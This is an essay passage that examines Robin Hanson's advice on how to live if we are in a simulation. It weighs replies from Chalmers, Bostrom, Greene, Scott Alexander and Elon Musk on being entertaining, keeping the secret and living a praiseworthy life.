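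Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts the chance that we are simulated at 0.1% to 1%. If we are, he thinks we should give substantial credence, perhaps 10%, 50% or 90%, to the simulation being so small or brief that many of our ordinary beliefs are false. He points out that people today run many small simulations, and that simulations of the whole planet, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate.

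Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, responds by counting people rather than simulations. If there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a thousand times as many people live in the large ones. Chalmers says that the figure of a million already allows for the difference in computing required. But if a one-person simulation needs a billionth as much computing, a million of them use only a thousandth of what the large one does, and less still if they last a few minutes. His example therefore assumes that simulators devote far more computing to large simulations. He suggests they might because science and prediction provide clear motives for simulating whole societies, while it is hard to see why anyone would want to simulate a person alone in a room for a few minutes. He still allows at least one chance in ten that a simulation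 like ours would be small.

Chalmers's argument against simulations of intermediate size, such as a single city, seems stronger. He imagines being in New York and remembering a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. He thinks only something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel could have produced the other side of the conversation. The same goes for everyone else with whom New Yorkers have had rich interactions, and for many of the people those people know, so the simulators would soon need to simulate billions of people. Advanced language models might stand in for some of them, but Chalmers counts these as high-grade simulations too, and thinks it is far from clear that convincing human behavior is possible without consciousness.

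Tomasik similarly concludes that if you are simulated, your friends and family probably are too, and that it might be easiest to simulate everyone. He can think of few groups cut off enough to leave out, apart from isolated peoples in the Amazon. This counts against Hanson's suggestion that there may be no Ethiopia, at least if the simulation runs for years. The objection is weaker for a simulation of a single evening, because there may be no time for contact with anyone in Ethiopia.

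Hanson's advice applies to distant people and gives no reason to neglect anyone we meet. The effect is modest even for distant people. If p is 0.2 and distant people are crude programs in half of all simulations, helping them loses a tenth of its expected value. A doner who thought that money did ten times as much good in Ethiopia as at home should then think it does nine times as much. If distant people are crude programs in only one simulation in ten, the loss is 2%, and it can never exceed p. Tomasik says that such limited simulations may be the first good justification for giving "slightly" more moral weight to people nearby.

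Dainton thinks it would be clearly wrong to act without regard for consequences just because they might not be real. He also doubts that anyone could follow all of Hanson's advice at once, and suspects that the attempt might make a person obnoxious enough to hasten their own end.

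## Keeping the simulators interested and satisfied

The rest of Hanson's advice depends on what the simulators enjoy, want to learn or approve of. Hanson attaches an "if" to every piece of it, and each "if" is a guess about their tastes or habits:

| If the simulators … | then … |
|---|---|
| prefer entertaining simulations | be dramatic |
| care more about pivotal people and events | expect to be near such events, and try to bring them about |
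| sometimes play famous people, and stop when they aren't enjoying it | keep famous people happy, or at least interested |
| tend to keep the people they find interesting | stay interesting to the famous people nearby |
| prefer worlds that resemble their recorded history | make the world look likely to become rich |
| stop once enough inhabitants are confident of the truth | keep too many others from finding out |
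| reward and punish people for how they lived | live a life they would praise |

### Drama, pivotal events and famous people

Tastes in entertainment vary with time and culture, so Hanson recommends relying on the qualities good stories share almost everywhere. He suggests being funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic or heroic. Even martyrdom might benefit the martyr if the story is so compelling that other descendants also want to simulate that person.

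Unlike the party guest, who wants the present simulation to last, the martyr hopes to be simulated again. Suppose someone who would have lived to 80 dies heroically at 40, and the simulators then run that life three more times, each time ending at 40. The four runs total 160 years of life instead of 80, but the martyr gains only if the people in the later runs somehow count as the same person.

Hanson's advice about pivotal events combines an inference with an action, and the inference is sounder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real person in a thousand lives close to a pivotal event, that half of all simulated people do, and that p, the probability of being simulated, is 0.2. Someone who can't yet tell whether the events around them will prove pivotal should put the chance at 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10%, instead of 0.1%.

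Conversely, someone who can tell that nothing pivotal is happening nearby should lower p from 20% to about 11%, because simulators with these tastes rarely simulate such lives. Many people are probably closer to this position, which slightly weakens all of Hanson's advice for them.

Hanson thinks simulators would be less likely to remove someone who takes part in pivotal events, or to end the simulation. Trying to cause such events makes sense only if the simulators respond to what their subjects do. If they chose a battle from their records and simulated the soldiers in it, the soldiers are near a pivotal event because of that choice, and we can't infer from it whether heroism would prolong their simulation. Hanson also warns that a simulation might stop soon after its most interesting event ends, and suggests trying to keep the event going. If so, people at a pivotal event are at risk once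 it is over, while someone in an uneventful village may be in a simulation with no such deadline.

Bostrom makes a similar inference when he asks, "What if one is Elon Musk?" He suggests that world-famous people may have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation. Such a person might feel that the odds against being in that position were a billion to one, and look for a better explanation than coincidence. Partial simulations would provide one, because prominent people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience.

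The richest person's astonishment at their position is not by itself evidence that they are simulated, since somebody would be the richest person in the world, and just as astonished, even if no simulation existed. The ratio of simulated to real people in such a position could be evidence, but its effect may be tiny. If there are a thousand simulated plumbers for every real one, a plumber's credence that they are simulated should be 99.9%, and if there are a million simulated film stars for every real one, a film star's should be 99.9999%. Fame makes a large difference only if simulations of ordinary people are rare. Bostrom's original argument gives the plumber and the star the same credence, because it treats everyone with human-type experiences as one group. Anyone who divides that group by fame has to explain which other facts about a life should also divide it.

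In Bostrom's scenario, the simulators may simulate the extras only while those extras interact with the key figures. Anyone who is conscious while alone can therefore rule out being such an extra.

The advice to please famous people depends on a longer chain of guesses. The simulators must take part in their own simulations, prefer famous roles, and quit when they stop having fun. If these are independent and each has an even chance, the chance of all three is one in eight. With p at 0.2, this falls to 2.5%, and a simulator must also be playing the particular famous person in the room. The advice is easy to follow, though, since most people who dine with celebrities already try to be good company.

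### Elon Musk's version

Elon Musk has turned Hanson's advice to be entertaining into a prediction about which simulations survive. Outlook Business reports in *Elon Musk on Kamath’s WTF Podcast* that he said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in late 2025 that an advanced civilization could create millions or billions of worlds and would discard the less interesting ones because they yield little insight. He told Kamath, "You're most likely a distillation of what's interesting."

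In February 2026 he repeated the idea to Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said people already stop putting effort into simulations that are getting boring, so if we are in one, the most interesting outcome is the most likely. He thought arguably the most important thing was to stay interesting enough that whoever is running us keeps paying the computing bill.

Musk returned to the subject in October on The Builders, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. *Elon Musk diz que há 50% de chance de vivermos em uma simulação* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that he put the chance that we are simulated at 50%. He had asked a physicist and a computer scientist over dinner, and they had answered 0% and 100%. He again said that simulators cut boring simulations short, that our existence means ours is interesting, and that not being boring matters most. With p at 50%, the earlier outrageous dinner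 story would be worth telling if the gain were more than 100, ten times the embarrassment.

If simulators do behave this way, Musk is right about how the past will look to survivors. Suppose 1,000 simulated worlds are about to hold an election, and the result will be dull in 900 of them and dramatic in 100. The simulators then stop 850 of the dull worlds. A year later, 100 of the 150 remaining worlds remember a dramatic result, so the interesting outcome looks like the likely one. But before the vote, people should still have given a dull result a 90% chance. Musk partly acknowledges this when he tells Patel that we get either the interesting outcome or annihilation.

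The survival of an interesting world is also no evidence that anyone is removing the boring ones. Suppose simulators start two equally large batches of worlds, and one world in ten turns out interesting in each. They stop all the boring worlds in the first batch and let everything run in the second. Both batches end up with the same number of interesting worlds, so people in an interesting world have learned nothing about which batch they are in. People in a boring world could rule out the first batch.

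Even if simulators do stop boring worlds, our survival shows only that ours has been interesting enough so far, not that any particular act prolonged it. Collison joked that we had been "renewed for the next season", but even if we had been, we wouldn't know what the simulators liked. Musk believes that they like irony, citing the examples that OpenAI is closed and Stability AI unstable. But he chose these examples after the fact, and names that fit their companies wouldn't come to mind.

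Musk's argument also concerns the whole world. If the simulators are judging all of human history, hardly any of the more than eight billion people alive can affect their judgment. Drama is most useful to an ordinary person in small simulations like Hanson's party, so Musk's advice makes more sense for him than for most of the podcast's listeners.

### Looking likely to become rich

Hanson reasons that if descendants are more likely to simulate worlds that resemble their recorded history, people who want their own world to continue should want it to match that record. We don't know what the record contains, but we know that history led to descendants rich and powerful enough to run simulations. We should therefore want our world to look as if it is heading toward the same outcome. Since simulators could inspect everything in our world, the only dependable way to make it look likely to become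 rich is to make that outcome actually likely.

Finney replied that simulators might be exploring alternative histories, in which case worlds that fall into "the same old predictable track" would bore them. Or they might be forcing the simulation along a general historical path while observing the social details, so nothing we do would matter in the long run. In either case, he wrote, we could stop working so hard to improve the world.

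If the simulators force history along a path, our efforts achieve nothing, which weakens the advice but doesn't reverse it. If repetition bores the simulators, that could reverse the advice, but only if they find a poor world more interesting than a rich one, and there are many unfamiliar ways to become rich. Finney's reply therefore seems to weaken the advice rather than cancel it.

If simulators often stop before a civilization needs enormous computing power, the safest world is one that always seems to be approaching great wealth but never reaches it, and few people would want to aim for that. Most people already prefer prosperity to collapse for ordinary reasons, and one person has little influence on either, so this part of Hanson's advice gives them almost nothing new to do.

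### Keeping the secret

Hanson says that if simulations tend to end when enough inhabitants become confident that they live in one, those who want to live long might want to stop too many others from finding out. But if many people in the original history said they were probably living in a simulation, a similar number can safely say so in a simulated one, and it might even be a problem if too few did.

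Mark Walker thought the right behavior depends on the experimenters' aims. He allowed that Hanson's advice might be right if they wanted to see what happens when creatures discover that they are simulated. Hanson answered that simulators studying their own past would allow suspicion but not proof. People in the original history could suspect that they were simulated, but they couldn't have had proof, because it wasn't true.

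The philosopher Preston Greene applied similar reasoning to physics in his 2020 paper, "The Termination Risks of Simulation Science". As Bostrom summarizes it, empirical evidence that we are in a simulation would make our history diverge from unsimulated ones. If the simulators wanted to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop, the simulation would then be much less useful to them, and they might shut it down.

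In 2014, the physicist Silas Beane and two colleagues proposed a test of this kind. They suggested looking for a directional pattern in the highest-energy cosmic rays, which might appear if the simulators had built space on a regular grid. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, since physicists' own simulations already use improved grids that remove these patterns. He also thinks it would be extremely wasteful to cover the observable universe with a uniform grid. Simulators could also alter the instrument readings if necessary.

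Bostrom nevertheless agrees with Greene that if a decisive test existed, we should probably not carry it out. He also considers attempts to "hack" the simulation foolish because they can't work, and thinks they would be more foolish if they could. He compares them to smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion.

He exempts philosophical argument. Simulated and unsimulated civilizations would both work through the simulation argument and draw the same conclusions, so it wouldn't make their histories diverge. This exemption is close to Hanson's distinction between suspicion and proof. It also covers Hanson's paper, since real people can't rule out being simulated either, and some of them would presumably write papers about how to live in a simulation.

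Greene also made the case in the New York Times in 2019, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that August in *Don’t Fear The Simulators*, on Slate Star Codex. Alexander argues that simulators who can run billions of minds should be able to monitor them all, so they would know about the planned tests and could fake the results. They have presumably run thousands or millions of other worlds in which somebody thought of the same tests. Every civilization probably wonders at some stage whether it is simulated, including the one the simulators are trying to reproduce, so the simulators can't panic each time it happens.

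Faking the result would suit even the simulators Greene has in mind. They want a history like an unsimulated one, in which the test finds no sign of a simulation. A faked negative result would let that history continue, whereas shutting down the simulation would end it. The danger Greene describes therefore comes mainly from simulators who notice the discovery, care about it, and can't or won't correct it.

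One of Alexander's readers doubted that anyone would be watching. The reader had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them, and imagined a simulator who looks at the output only after the run has finished. The test would then be harmless, but being entertaining would be useless too, because the simulator would make no decisions until the run was over. Another reader suggested that the simulation might be a test of whether its inhabitants can work out the truth, with a huge reward for succeeding. This is Walker's idea of a curious experimenter with a reward added, and secrecy would be a mistake for people in such a simulation.

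### Living a praiseworthy life

If our descendants like to play "a moral God", Hanson suggests living in a way they would consider praiseworthy. We would first have to work out what moral views people willing to play God share. He says it would be inconsistent of them to put much emphasis on humility, but that moral views are often inconsistent.

Finney thought that our descendants might share moral views common today and punish uncaring behavior. Bostrom considers it conceivable that simulators would reward people according to familiar moral or religious norms, and finds this a little more credible because the simulators may descend from humans who recognized those norms. The simulators could also give people an afterlife in another simulation or at their own level of reality. This matters for Hanson's calculation because a reward after death doesn't depend on the present simulation continuing.

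In his 2003 paper, Bostrom extends the idea to the simulators. They can't be sure that they aren't simulated, so they too have to consider that someone may judge them. Even the unsimulated civilization at the bottom has this reason to behave ethically, because it doesn't know that it isn't simulated. That gives everyone else a further reason to behave ethically, presumably because simulators who take morality seriously are more likely to reward it. Bostrom describes the result as a possible "universal ethical imperative" that everyone would have a selfish reason to obey.

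This circle could strengthen a shared moral code, but it can't determine the code's content. If simulators at every level expected their own judges to reward obedience or conquest, the same reasoning would spread those values instead. One of Alexander's readers compared this to having "a God without revelation", since the simulators might hold moral views that most of us reject.

The amount of suffering in the world also suggests that the circle is weak. Simulators who feared a judge with ordinary human morals would hesitate to run a history containing so many wars and famines. Bostrom mentions an alternative, that nobody really suffers and all memories of suffering are false, but he calls it farfetched and notes that a person can seriously entertain it only when they aren't suffering.

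### Conflicts among the pieces of advice

Violence is on Hanson's list of dramatic qualities, but a simulator with conventional morals would punish it. Someone who thought the simulators were equally likely to be an audience seeking entertainment or a moral judge would have little reason to choose violence over humor or heroism, which could please both. Violence is a bad choice anyway because of its effects in the real world, where it harms people and brings no reward from simulators. With p, the probability of living in a simulation, at 0.2, the real world has four fifths of the weight in the decision.

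The advice to keep interesting events from ending is harmless at a party, but in a war it means prolonging the fighting. A moral judge would condemn that, and it might also reduce the world's chances of becoming rich.

The possibility of being judged also conflicts with the earlier advice to care less about others. A donor who gives slightly less to distant people because they might be crude programs saves a little money, but a simulator who can read the donor's mind might consider this callous. If the punishment is severe, even a small chance of such a judge could outweigh the saving. But a judge might also approve of giving help where it is most likely to reach someone who can feel it.

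Ordinary people can be dramatic with less risk of departing from recorded history than powerful people can. A comedian can be as outrageous as they like without changing the course of history. A head of state who provokes a crisis to keep the simulators watching might cause history to diverge from the record, and at p = 0.2 there is a four-in-five chance that the crisis is real and no simulators are watching.
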